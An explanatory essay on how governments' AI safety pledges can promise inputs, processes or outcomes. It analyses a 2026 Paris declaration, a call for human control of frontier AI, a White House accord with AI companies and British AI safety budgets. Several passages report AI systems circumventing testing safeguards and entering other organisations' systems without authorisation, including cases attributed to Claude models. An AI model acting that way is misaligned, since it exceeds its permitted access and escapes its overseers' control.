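# Input, process and outcome commitments in state AI safety pledges

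## What a government can promise

Governments have begun to make pledges to one another about AI safety, mostly in summit declarations and joint statements. A pledge is a public promise from one government to others, whether or not it is legally binding. Pledges on AI safety concern the serious harm that advanced systems might do or help people do. Many of them cover frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at any given time, so the same pledge can apply to quite different systems two years later. Several governments have also set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and research their risks. Britain's is called the AI Security Institute.

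A state that promises to spend money keeps its word by spending it, whatever the result, while a state that promises a safe result has to produce one and then convince others that it did. Anyone drafting a pledge, or judging another state's, needs to know which kind of promise it makes.

### From resources to results

A public programme uses resources to carry out activities that are meant to produce results. A ministry obtains a budget and hires specialists, who test models, inspect companies or write guidance. The models on the market may later be less dangerous than they would otherwise have been. Success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next, because a well-funded office may do little and a busy one may do the wrong things. A government can promise the resources, the activities or the results, and this choice determines the form of the pledge.

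An *input pledge* is a promise to devote resources such as money, staff or computing time to AI safety. A *process pledge* is a promise to carry out stated procedures, such as testing and incident reporting, or to require others to do so. An *outcome pledge* is a promise to achieve a stated result, such as keeping risk within a set limit or ensuring that no AI model exceeds a given capability.

Suppose a government wants no released model to help an amateur build a biological weapon. An input pledge towards that goal might read, with invented figures, "We will spend €40 million a year on research into the biological misuse of AI, and employ thirty specialists." Other states could check the budget for the money and count the posts. The government would keep the pledge by spending the money and hiring the specialists, even if they never saw a model before its release, or did good work that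 no developer used.

A process pledge with the same aim might read, "No developer may release a frontier model in our country until our AI safety institute has tested whether it helps people without biological training to make a weapon." This pledge applies to the models themselves, but it requires a test without setting a pass mark, so a developer could release a model even if the test showed that it gives such help. The test might also be a poor one. A written quiz on virology, for example, does not show whether a novice in a laboratory gets further with the model than without it.

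As an outcome pledge, it would read, "No model released in our country will materially raise an amateur's chance of building a biological weapon." The government promises the aim itself and may pursue it however it likes. It is hard to check whether the pledge is being kept, because few amateurs try, those who do keep quiet, and one would expect most years to pass without an attack anyway. Somebody also has to decide what "materially" means and what baseline to use, since amateurs already have textbooks and search engines. In practice the government would probably use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters, such as the success rate of novices in a controlled trial.

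Promises about the same subject can be different kinds of commitment. Founding an institute is an input commitment, while having it test every frontier model is a process commitment. Government computing time for safety researchers is also an input, but a cap on the computation that companies may use to train a model restricts AI development, so it belongs with the limits on capability.

### Three tests for a pledge

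Verifiability is how confidently other states can determine whether a government kept its pledge, and how much effort and intrusion that takes. Published accounts take little effort to read. Checking the biological test is harder because an outsider would want to see the questions. The institute has good reason to keep them secret, because a detailed list might help the kind of person it worries about.

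Comparability is the extent to which two states' pledges can be measured on the same scale. A pledge of forty million euros, for example, represents a much greater effort for Luxembourg than for Germany. Climate diplomacy faced this problem early. The UN climate convention obliges all its parties to publish inventories of their emissions using "comparable methodologies", a duty that the International Court of Justice quotes in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. AI safety has no common unit like the tonnes used to measure emissions.

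A pledge's tie to risk reduction is how much the risk falls because the government kept it. Research that the ministry would have funded anyway therefore doesn't count. Hale (2017), in *Under What Conditions Does International Review Alter National Policy?*, distinguishes compliance, which is behaviour that meets the terms of an agreement, from cooperation, which is behaviour that produces joint gains. His example is a trade agreement that caps tariffs. A country complies by staying under the cap, but trade grows only if it sets a tariff that lets more goods in. A state can also cooperate without fully complying. Many states fall short of the World Health Organization's demanding International Health Regulations, but Hale notes that the regulations still help them improve their health systems in ways that reduce the international spread of disease. A perfect record of kept pledges may therefore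 mean only that the pledges were easy to keep.

A natural starting assumption is that pledges early in the chain from inputs to outcomes are easier to check, while later ones are closer to the goal. If so, a drafter has to give up some relevance to make a pledge easier to check. The assumption may be wrong, because a finance ministry can relabel old spending as AI safety spending, which makes spending harder to check than it looks, and some outcomes leave traces that anyone can see. The later sections test the assumption against AI pledges and older regimes in defence spending, nuclear safety, public health and whaling.

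### Pledge-and-review, and the force of law

Under pledge-and-review, each state sets its own promise and others examine its performance. The best-known case is the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change. Its predecessor, the Kyoto Protocol, committed certain developed countries to individual emission targets negotiated among the parties, whereas under the Paris Agreement each country writes its own "nationally determined contribution". Hale describes this as moving the hard work of raising countries' efforts from negotiation to review. Review usually starts with a report on what the state has done, written by the state or by independent groups and often measured against some standard. Other governments, experts or campaigners then question the state, and sometimes a final assessment follows. The Paris Agreement has three such procedures. One examines each state's implementation, another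 assesses all states' collective progress, and in the third an expert committee helps struggling states but cannot punish them. How freely a state may set its own promise is still an open legal question. Rajamani, in *The International Court of Justice on the Mitigation Obligations*, finds that the court's 2025 opinion narrowed that freedom on paper, but that national determination still dominates oversight and review.

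A pledge's legal status is a separate choice from its form. A treaty can oblige a state only to spend money, and a non-binding communiqué can promise a strict limit on risk. In *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, Raustiala (2005) distinguishes an agreement's legal status, the depth of the policy change it demands, and the machinery for monitoring it. All three vary considerably in practice. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, on security and human rights in Europe, was not legally binding, but the 2002 treaty in which the United States and Russia agreed to cut their strategic nuclear weapons was. Legal force also does not show that a promise is demanding. Hale quotes an earlier study of environmental agreements by David Victor and Raustiala, which found that states comply with binding treaties largely because the commitments are modest. It also found that non-binding agreements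 often contain bolder commitments, which states meet less often but which influence their behaviour more.

### Obligations of conduct and of result

A drafter who takes a pledge to a foreign ministry's lawyers will encounter an older distinction that international lawyers make between obligations of conduct and obligations of result. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that codifies international law, explained in its 1999 report that the distinction comes from French law. A doctor's duty to make best efforts for a patient is an obligation of conduct. Someone under an obligation of result has in effect guaranteed the outcome.

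The International Law Commission included obligations of conduct and obligations of result in its draft articles on state responsibility, which set out when a state answers for breaking an international obligation and what follows if it does. In the version adopted on first reading in 1996, Article 20 dealt with obligations to adopt a particular course of conduct, Article 21 with obligations to achieve a specified result "by means of its own choice", and Article 23 with duties to prevent an event. Roberto Ago, the commission member who introduced the distinction, had reversed which obligation was stricter. In French law, the obligation of conduct is the lighter one because it only requires an effort, such as a doctor trying to cure a patient. In Ago's articles it was the stricter one because the state could not choose how to act. Lawyers who use the same two terms may therefore hold opposite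 views about which obligation is stricter.

The final articles of 2001 leave the distinction out. The International Law Commission dropped it in 1999, when it simplified the chapter on breach. The main reason was that the distinction describes what states have to do, whereas the articles cover the consequences of failing to do it, which were the same for both kinds of obligation. In *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, Tomka, the chairman of the drafting committee, said in 2001 that no government had asked for any of the deleted provisions back. Some members of the commission had wanted to keep the distinction, in part because it helps to fix the moment of a breach. In the commission's *Summary record of the 2571st meeting* (1999), Bruno Simma defended it as a useful idea whose value was "cognitive rather than normative", and therefore proposed moving it to the commentary.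 It remains in the official commentary to Article 12, where the commission says that the distinction may help to establish when a breach has occurred, but that it is not exclusive and seems to have no specific consequences for the articles.

The legal distinction between obligations of conduct and obligations of result only partly matches the three forms of pledge. An unqualified outcome pledge is an obligation of result, and a process pledge that spells out the procedure is an obligation of conduct in Ago's sense. But a promise to spend €40 million by a certain date is an input pledge, and a French lawyer could well call it an obligation of result because it guarantees the spending. In 2025 the International Court of Justice similarly classed the duty to prepare, communicate and maintain a national climate contribution as an obligation of result, although preparing and filing a plan is a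 process in the terms used here.

The lawyers are asking how firmly the state has bound itself, or how much choice of means it keeps, and the three forms ask where in the chain the promise sits. A drafter has to settle both points. Each form comes in a firm and a soft version:

| Form | The state guarantees | The state promises to try |
|---|---|---|
| Input | "We will spend €40 million a year on research into biological misuse." | "We will ask parliament for €40 million a year." |
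| Process | "No developer may release a frontier model before our institute has tested it." | "We will work with developers towards testing before release." |
| Outcome | "No released model will materially help an amateur build a biological weapon." | "We will take all appropriate steps to prevent such a model." |

The soft outcome pledge in the last cell names a result but obliges the state only to make an effort, so the state can break it even if nothing goes wrong. In the 1999 debate James Crawford, who was then in charge of the draft, gave the example of the duty to protect foreign embassies. A state that fails to take appropriate steps may be in breach even if no intruder ever comes. By the same reasoning, a government that let untested models onto the market could break such a pledge in a year without any attacks. Another member, Economides, complained that many states wrongly believed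 obligations of conduct never made them responsible. If the obligation is a legal one, a failure of due diligence can make a state responsible.

The commission's 1999 report also records a remark that the two kinds of obligation form a continuum, and that where an obligation falls on it depends on a subjective view of how likely success is in that field. This fits AI well, because nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a released model will stay harmless. A cautious ministry will tend to promise effort when it cannot be sure of the result.

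### The state promises and the company acts

A government that pledges defence spending pays the money itself, but when it makes a pledge about AI, private companies build, test and release most of the models, many of them in other countries. Companies sometimes make their own promises alongside a government's, as nine did when they signed Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) with nine governments, but the state is still responsible for keeping its pledges to other states.

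Climate change is the closer parallel, since governments make the promises but companies and households produce most of the emissions. According to Freshfields' *ICJ issues landmark Advisory Opinion on States’ legal obligations*, the International Court of Justice held in 2025 that a state's duty to protect the climate system includes regulating private actors. On that view, a state cannot excuse itself by pointing out that a company did the damage. Under the commission's 1996 draft, too, a breach depended on what the government itself did or failed to do, because the conduct of people not acting on a state's behalf was not an act of the state. An unqualified outcome pledge goes further because the government has promised the result itself, so a company's careless release puts the government in breach even if its regulators did everything one could ask.

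The gap affects the three kinds of pledge unequally. A government can keep an input pledge almost on its own, by approving the money and hiring the staff. To keep a process pledge, it needs access to the model, which requires either a law or the company's consent. An outcome pledge depends on every developer whose models reach the country, including foreign ones. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numerical values that make it work, anyone can copy them across a border. A state with no frontier developer on its territory could truthfully promise that no dangerous model will be built there, but the promise would change nothing.

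Verification also has two steps, because other states have to find out whether the government made the rule it promised and then whether the companies obeyed it. They can usually check the first by reading a published statute. To check the second, they need test records and training logs held by the companies, which the promising government itself may have no right to see.

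## Sorting the clauses of a declaration

A declaration on AI safety rarely contains a single pledge. One paragraph may combine a promise by governments, a promise by companies and a remark that binds nobody, so a verdict on the whole text will be too kind to some parts and too harsh on others. It works better to take the text apart and put four questions to each clause:

1. Whom does the clause bind?
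2. Have they promised a resource, an act or a state of affairs?
3. Does the clause contain a number or a date?
4. What evidence would show a breach?

The grammatical subject of a clause usually shows whom it binds, which may be governments, companies or a "we" that covers both. The verb shows whether they have promised anything. Signatories who "commit" or "agree" to act have made a promise, those who "recognise the importance" of acting have only expressed an opinion, and those who "call on" others to act have made a request. A sentence with two promises needs to be split, because one may be far easier to check than the other.

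A clause is an input commitment if it promises a resource, a process commitment if it promises an act, and an outcome commitment if it promises a state of affairs. Where the wording is unclear, a reader can sort the clause by the evidence a signatory would need to prove it had kept the promise. For an input pledge, a budget line or a staff list would be enough. A process pledge would require a record that somebody did something, such as a test report. An outcome pledge would require a measurement of something in the world, such as how much a model helps novices with a dangerous task.

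Adding a number or date to a commitment doesn't change its form, but it often determines whether anyone can say that a signatory has failed. A government that promises to "set up a reporting office" can say for years that it is working on it, but if it promises to set one up by 30 June, anyone can check on 1 July whether the office exists.

The description of a breach should name an event or document that another government could realistically find out about. If nobody can think of one, nobody can check the clause as written, even if its verb is firm.

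### The Paris declaration of November 2026

The Paris declaration on AI safety and security is a good text to practise on because both governments and companies signed it, on 9 November 2026. President Emmanuel Macron of France, who hosted the meeting, said afterwards that everyone had made commitments on three priorities: independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, alerts about serious incidents, and the responsibility of developers. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions but that the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

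Establishing whom the declaration binds takes some work because the official copies differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups, and notes that the text remains open to new endorsements. A day later, Government.nl listed nine governments and nine companies. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had joined the list, while the Japanese company Sakana AI and all four civil society groups were missing. Several promises are in the name of "policy makers, researchers and developers", yet no research group appears on the Dutch list. The preamble also varies, as the Dutch copy and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian copy does not. Anyone holding a state to such a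 text should first establish which version it signed.

The table below lists each promise that signatories make under the declaration's three main headings. It uses the Dutch copy and replaces the text's "policy makers" with "governments". None of the promises contains a number or a date.

| Promise | Who makes it | Form | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | Governments, researchers and developers | Process | No framework appears, though without a deadline it may still be on its way |
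| Reinforce technical cooperation | All signatories | Process | Hard to say, unless cooperation stops |
| Publish the non-sensitive findings of evaluations in a standard format | All signatories | Process | Outsiders learn of an evaluation whose harmless findings stayed unpublished |
| Create a shared public repository | All signatories | Input | No repository exists |
| Ensure strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | All signatories | Process | An authority finds that a developer ignored a standard |
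| Disclose models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | Process | Internal papers reveal a risk that the developer knew about and kept quiet |
| Support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, where appropriate | Developers | Process | A developer turns evaluators away without a good reason |
| Implement fail-safe mechanisms to shut down models within their control | Developers | Process | A developer has no means of halting a model that it runs |
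| Work on a clear governance structure | Developers | Process | A developer does no such work |
| Share information, report, and have early warning systems | Governments, researchers and developers | Process | A signatory keeps a serious incident to itself |
| Offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels | Governments | Process | A country has no channel, or an employer punishes someone for using one |

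Ten of the eleven promises are process pledges, one is an input pledge, and none is an outcome pledge. Some of these classifications are debatable. The repository counts as an input because showing that it exists would be enough to show that the pledge was kept. A whistleblower channel is also a kind of facility, but it is of little use unless somebody receives the reports and protects the people who send them, so it counts as a process pledge. Reclassifying either one would still leave no outcome pledges.

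The shutdown promise comes closest to an outcome commitment. People want developers to be able to stop their models at any moment, but the developers promise to install the means of doing so. An outcome version might say that a developer can halt any model it runs within one minute, which a surprise drill could test. The words "within their control" also exclude copies of a model that other people run after its developer has published the weights.

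None of the promises includes a number or a deadline, or assigns a task to a particular ministry, regulator or AI safety institute. Four mention the state in general terms: "policy makers" share the promises on the common framework and information sharing and alone promise the whistleblower channels, while "competent national authorities" set or recognise the safety standards. Six promises bind governments and companies jointly, four bind only developers, and one binds only governments.

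Joint promises are hard to enforce because, if eighteen signatories promise a common framework and none appears, each can blame the other seventeen. The promise to publish findings applies only to "our evaluations". A government that evaluates no models therefore keeps it without publishing anything, and one that evaluates many decides for itself which findings are sensitive. The promise on compliance also depends on what each country has already done. Where the authorities have set no standards, developers have nothing to comply with, but if an authority set a maximum level of risk, the same promise would commit the signatories to an outcome.

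Six more clauses acknowledge something without promising any action. All signatories affirm that everyone in the AI ecosystem is responsible according to their role, and they recognise that existing international networks can help make evaluations comparable. Governments recognise that the law should clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage. Developers acknowledge the risk that people will remove safeguards from models, and recognise the importance of continuous risk management inside their companies.

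The remaining acknowledgement concerns incident reporting, one of Macron's three priorities. The signatories commit to reporting in general. But on details, such as a shared classification of incidents and timely information about serious cyber and AI control incidents, they only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements. No signatory has promised to report a specific type of incident to a named recipient within a set time.

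Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration lacks enforcement, and also observes that it sets no shared limits on risk. The table supports the point about limits, since a limit on risk would be an outcome pledge. Penalties would add little to the present text, because most of its pledges have no dates and nobody could say when they were due. The wording would have to improve first, though the pledges need not be more ambitious. Governments could have written, "By 30 June 2027 each of us will name the office that receives whistleblowers' reports on AI, and every year we will publish how many it received." That would still be a process pledge, but any journalist could check it.

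### The Call for Control of September 2026

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) came out seven weeks before the Paris meeting and carries the names of leaders from twenty countries and the president of the European Commission. Its central sentence reads, "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control." This has the form of an outcome because it describes a state of affairs, but it binds nobody in particular, and the text includes no measure of control.

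Without a measure of human control, readers of the declaration can disagree about whether control had already been lost when the leaders signed. A few lines earlier, the leaders note that AI systems have recently circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. One reader could conclude that AI had already escaped human control, while another could answer that people noticed the intrusions and stopped them, so control held. A proxy, such as the number of times a year that a developer's models enter a system without permission, could settle the dispute, although a government would then have to decide what number it could accept and how it would hear of each case.

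The leaders then make three numbered requests. They call on companies to develop safety protocols with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. They call on governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They call on UN member states to explore creating an international institution that could, among other things, convene states when models cross capability thresholds (stated levels of ability).

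All three are requests, so strictly speaking the Call contains no pledges. The request to companies is the oddest, because a company can test its own models but only a government can make testing mandatory for everyone, and the signatories were heads of government. The other two requests cover the signatories, who lead governments and, except for the Commission's president, UN member states. But they address the signatories as part of a large group, so a leader who did nothing afterwards could say the appeal was to governments in general.

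Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both texts, so their September requests can be compared with the November text. In September they asked for mandatory testing before deployment. In November the developers promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The September request for shared incident reporting became, in the details of the November text, a recognition that better reporting would be valuable. Writing a text that companies would also sign may have weakened the wording, but it turned a request to companies into a promise by some of them.

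### Founding an institute and exploring a mechanism

A pledge to found an AI safety institute counts as an input pledge, even though founding is an act, because the government would prove it with a budget, premises and a list of staff. An assessor should list any promise about the institute's testing separately, because otherwise the government may take credit for the testing as soon as the institute opens.

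A description of an institution's powers is not a procedure. The Call for Control describes a body "able to" set standards, enable verification and convene states, but such a body might never use these abilities. The same applies to national plans. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), President Donald Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Other governments could easily check the board's size, but to learn whether it oversees anything, they would need to know which models it must examine, what it may demand from companies and what happens when it objects.

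A promise to explore a mechanism is a process pledge, because exploring is an act. It is among the weakest process pledges, since a single meeting could fulfil it, as could a memo concluding that the idea is premature. The Paris signatories committed to even less. They recognised the value "of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" without promising to explore it.

A promise to explore a mechanism can still be the honest choice when governments disagree about whether they want one. A drafter can make that promise checkable by saying who will do the exploring, by when, and what they will produce. For example, the clause could read, "Our incident-response agencies will publish a joint report by 30 September that recommends for or against a shared reporting mechanism and gives reasons." A government could keep that promise and still reject the mechanism, but the others would know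 when it had decided and why.

### Promises that governments obtain from companies

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", at the White House. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its main provisions. Each company is to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess them, and an independent board committee to oversee these arrangements.

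Every duty in the "super intelligence" safety accord falls on the companies, although a head of state also signed it. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, although the signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, adds that the White House announced no means of enforcement. If a company never hired an auditor, only that company would have broken its word. A comparison of state pledges should therefore count the accord as promises by six companies, not as a pledge by the US government.

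The provision on internal controls is hard to sort for another reason. It requires companies to implement controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and "to ensure that their models do not hack" or access systems in unintended ways. If the quoted words state the purpose of the controls, the provision is a process pledge, and a company with good controls keeps it even if a model breaks into a system. Mascellino's summary treats the ban on hacking as a separate duty, which would make it an outcome pledge that a single intrusion could break. The difference matters in practice because, as Mascellino also notes, Anthropic had already reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Separate sentences for the controls and the result would have removed the doubt.

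The accord originally had no dates. Administration officials met the companies on 3 December and agreed some, with SpaceX now on the list in place of xAI. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the deadlines, which fit the September provisions as follows:

| September provision | December step | Deadline | Form of the December step |
|---|---|---|---|
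| Internal controls on models | Announce a roadmap for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | Process |
| Internal controls on models | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 | Process |
| Internal team checks the controls | Form the team | 31 December 2026 | Input |
| External auditor assesses the controls | Hire the auditor | 31 December 2026 | Input |
| Board committee oversees the work | Aim to hold a committee meeting | 31 January 2027 | Process |

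The dates make the accord much easier to check than the Paris declaration. But for the team and the auditor, they apply to an earlier and easier step than the one the companies promised in September, which was independent assessments of whether the controls work. The December deadline covers only hiring the auditor, and as Stan points out, there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The board meeting has a date, but the commitment to hold it is weaker. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet, so a company that tried and failed could still say it had kept its word.

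Some of the Paris promises raise the same problem. When only developers commit to shutdown mechanisms, the governments that signed with them have not promised that the mechanisms will exist. The clause on safety standards also binds governments, because the "we" who commit to ensure compliance includes them. A government whose authorities set a standard and then ignored violations would be in breach along with the developer.

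A government that wants credit for companies' promises can add one of its own. It can at least promise to publish, by a fixed date, whether each company met its deadlines. It could go further and promise to introduce a bill if any company missed one. Either would be a process pledge that the government could keep without the companies' help and that other states could check without access to the models.

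## Pledging money and staff

On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) set out new spending on the risks of AI: an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute, £165 million for biosecurity, and up to £200 million in model credits (prepaid use of a company's AI models) from OpenAI and Anthropic. Britain did not promise this domestic spending to other countries, but another government could easily include similar sums in a declaration. Its drafter would have to decide whether to promise a fixed sum or a share, which spending counts, what baseline to use, how long the money lasts, and whether announcing it is enough.

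### A fixed sum or a share

Finance ministries tend to prefer a fixed sum because they know the cost in advance. Outsiders also know what figure to look for in the accounts. But inflation erodes a fixed sum, and it can look small beside a fast-growing industry. The institute's extra £120 million is about $160 million at the exchange rate in Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). Anthropic had operating expenses of more than $12 billion last year, according to the same report, so Britain's addition is little more than 1% of one company's annual costs.

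A pledge to devote a share of a total, such as AI research spending, to safety grows with that total. It also requires states to calculate the total in the same way. The share can rise without any new effort on safety if a government cuts its other AI research.

Scientists have mostly asked for safety to receive a share of research funding. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, issued a statement near Oxford in October 2023 calling on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and on governments to fund academic and non-profit research on safety and governance in at least the same proportion. *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024 by Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, repeated the one-third figure for large technology companies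 and public funders. It cited an estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. Neither text bases the one-third figure on an estimate of how much research the problem needs, so the figure is best read as a demand for a large change in priorities.

The dialogues' own requests soon became less specific. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) called for global research funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's AI research and development spending. More people can agree to a target that vague, but nobody could show that a government had missed it.

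Government spending on safety has stayed well below a third where a comparison is possible. Canada's 2024 budget included C$50 million for an AI safety institute in an AI package of C$2.4 billion, or about 2%, although most of the package was for computing infrastructure. In Britain, UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion directly to AI for 2026 to 2030, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. The AI Security Institute's planned budget over the same four years was £240 million. A rough calculation that counts all of the institute's money as safety research and none of the funder's puts safety at 13% of the combined total. Adding the whole £120 million from October raises that to 18%. Reaching a third would take £800 million for safety, more than twice what the institute has. The true share is probably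 somewhat higher than 18%, since some of the funder's grants will go to safety, but nobody can say by how much without a definition of safety research.

A pledge by OpenAI shows how promising a share of resources can go wrong. In July 2023 the company promised 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", over four years, to a new team working on the control of superintelligent AI. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, after the team had broken up, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and that the team never received anything close to the promised amount. Outsiders could not check either claim, because OpenAI published neither its total computing power nor the team's use. The words "to date" also fixed the total in 2023, so if OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, it could keep the promise with 2% of the new total.

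### What counts as AI safety

Reuters put the October package at around £600 million, and the public items on its list add up to £621 million. About two-thirds of that total, £415 million, is for the AI Security Institute, biosecurity and cyber defence. The rest includes £18 million for a chip design academy, £30 million for regional mayors and £60 million for a fund that invests in British companies. On Budget day, *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reported two further items: £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls, and £24 million for cyber security in public services such as hospitals and schools.

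How much of this Britain is spending on AI safety depends on the definition:

| Definition | What it includes | Package of 24 October | With the Budget-day items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Work on AI systems themselves: testing, research, and response when they escape control | £120 million | £160 million |
| Middle | The above, plus defences against biological and cyber threats | £415 million | £479 million |
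| Wide | The above, plus model credits from companies | Up to £615 million | Up to £679 million |

The wide total for 24 October is about five times the narrow one. It is close to Reuters' £600 million, but Reuters' total includes the mayors and the chip academy and leaves out the credits.

A narrow definition makes it difficult to pad the total, and two governments that use it will count much the same kind of work. But it leaves out spending that limits the damage if a dangerous model reaches the public. A vaccine, for example, is useful whether or not the person who released the pathogen had help from AI. The middle definition includes such defences, but governments were paying for vaccines and network security long before they worried about AI, and they could relabel some of that existing spending as AI safety.

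The £165 million for biosecurity shows how hard relabelling is to detect. Of this, £65 million is for surveillance of biological threats and for medical countermeasures against priority pathogens. Britain has had a biological security strategy since 2023, and the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* describes significant investment already pledged for a network of biosecurity centres. An outsider reading the announcement can't tell whether the £65 million is new money that ministers found because of AI or the next instalment of an older programme.

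The remaining £100 million is for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which has a clearer connection to AI. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the lab will start by using AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. This may be an excellent use of money, but it doesn't make any AI model safer. A drafter who wants to include such work should say so in the pledge and attach a list of the programmes that count, so that other states can check whether each one appeared in earlier budgets.

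The credits raise a different difficulty because they are gifts in kind. The Cabinet Office adds them to the government's £100 million to reach the lab's headline figure of "up to £300mn". OpenAI is to provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic is to provide up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that applies AI to biology, are offering models and expertise with no stated value.

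A company that donates credits sets their price, and serving an extra query usually costs it less than it charges. If the pledge offers "up to" a certain amount, a lab that uses a tenth of its allowance receives only a tenth of the gift. The credits still have value, especially if they come with access to models that the lab could not otherwise buy. But they come from companies, and the government cannot guarantee them. A state pledge should list them separately and give a quantity, such as hours of computing time, that doesn't change with the company's prices.

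### The baseline and the period

The AI Security Institute's "additional" £120 million comes on top of spending plans up to March 2030, which its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025), published a year before the Budget. Under those plans, the institute's annual funding would fall by 9% in cash terms, from £66 million in 2025/26 to £60 million in each of the next four years. DSIT described this as enough "to maintain current operations".

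If the institute's budget had stayed at £66 million a year, it would have received £264 million over the four years instead of the planned £240 million. If all the new money falls within those years, the first £24 million restores the 2025/26 level and the other £96 million is growth, before inflation. The institute's average annual budget would then be £90 million, 36% more than in 2025/26. A government will naturally quote the larger rise of 50%, which is measured against the planned £60 million a year.

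A baseline year that has already ended is harder to manipulate, because the accounts exist. A published plan shows what the government intended to do before it made the pledge, so it is the best available evidence of additionality, the part of the spending that would not have happened otherwise. But a government that expects to make a pledge next year can publish a low plan this year. The safest wording counts only spending above the level in the last completed year or the existing plan, whichever is higher.

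The 2009 climate finance pledge lacked such wording. Rich countries promised "new and additional" money for poorer ones, rising to $100 billion a year by 2020, but never agreed what it had to be additional to. The OECD, which keeps the official count, found that they passed $100 billion in 2022, two years late. Oxfam put the real value for that year at no more than $35 billion, largely because the official count includes loans at face value. More than a decade after the pledge, the two sides still disagreed about whether it had been kept, mostly because they used different definitions.

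HM Treasury didn't say over what period the institute would receive its £120 million, and neither did Reuters or Koopman, so an annual sum can't be calculated from their figures. If the institute spent everything in 2027/28, its budget would triple from £60 million to £180 million that year, then drop back to £60 million. If it spread the money evenly over the three financial years to March 2030, its budget would be £100 million a year. Before quoting an annual figure, a reader should check the Budget's costings or the department's later spending plans for a breakdown by financial year. The Treasury could have given an annual figure for the institute, as it did in the same announcement for studying AI's effect on jobs (£10 million a year).

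One-off sums suit equipment and buildings, but they are a poor way to pay for a testing team. Few specialists will leave a secure job for a post with one year of funding, and when a team breaks up, its members take their knowledge with them. A promise of annual funding over several years would solve this if it were kept, but no parliament can bind the next one, and plans change even within a government's term. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) schedules another spending review for 2027, which could reopen the figures for later years.

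### Announced, voted and spent

A minister announces public funding, the legislature appropriates it (authorises the spending by law), and an agency then spends it. A summit pledge can only be an announcement, but it can specify whether appropriating the money or spending it will count as keeping the pledge.

Announcements are the weakest evidence, partly because governments repeat them. The institute's £240 million appeared in the June 2025 spending review, and Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported it as part of £2 billion for the government's AI plan. It appeared again in the UK government's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*, and a third time in DSIT's spending plans. The repetition was open, but a foreign official adding up the press releases could easily have counted £720 million.

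Appropriation is better because budget laws are public and a government needs new authority to spend more than they allow. A difference between the appropriated and announced figures may have an innocent explanation. In 2025 the British government announced £42 million for a set of AI projects in public services, and the department requested about £40.5 million from Parliament after an adjustment for the formula that shares spending among the nations of the United Kingdom. However, legislatures usually vote on large totals. The AI Security Institute is part of a ministry that handles billions of pounds a year, and ministers can move money within those totals without asking Parliament about the institute specifically.

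Only the accounts show what an agency spent. DSIT warned that its planned figures were a guide and might not match its spending, because it wanted to be free to move money between years and reallocate unspent programme money. In Britain the National Audit Office, which is independent of the government, audits each department's accounts, and anyone can read them. However, accounts for a year that ends in March usually come out in the summer or later, and they may lack the necessary detail. DSIT's annual report for 2025/26 records that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, but this describes the institute's work, not its spending. A government can make its pledge much easier to check by promising to publish a single audited figure for AI safety spending each year.

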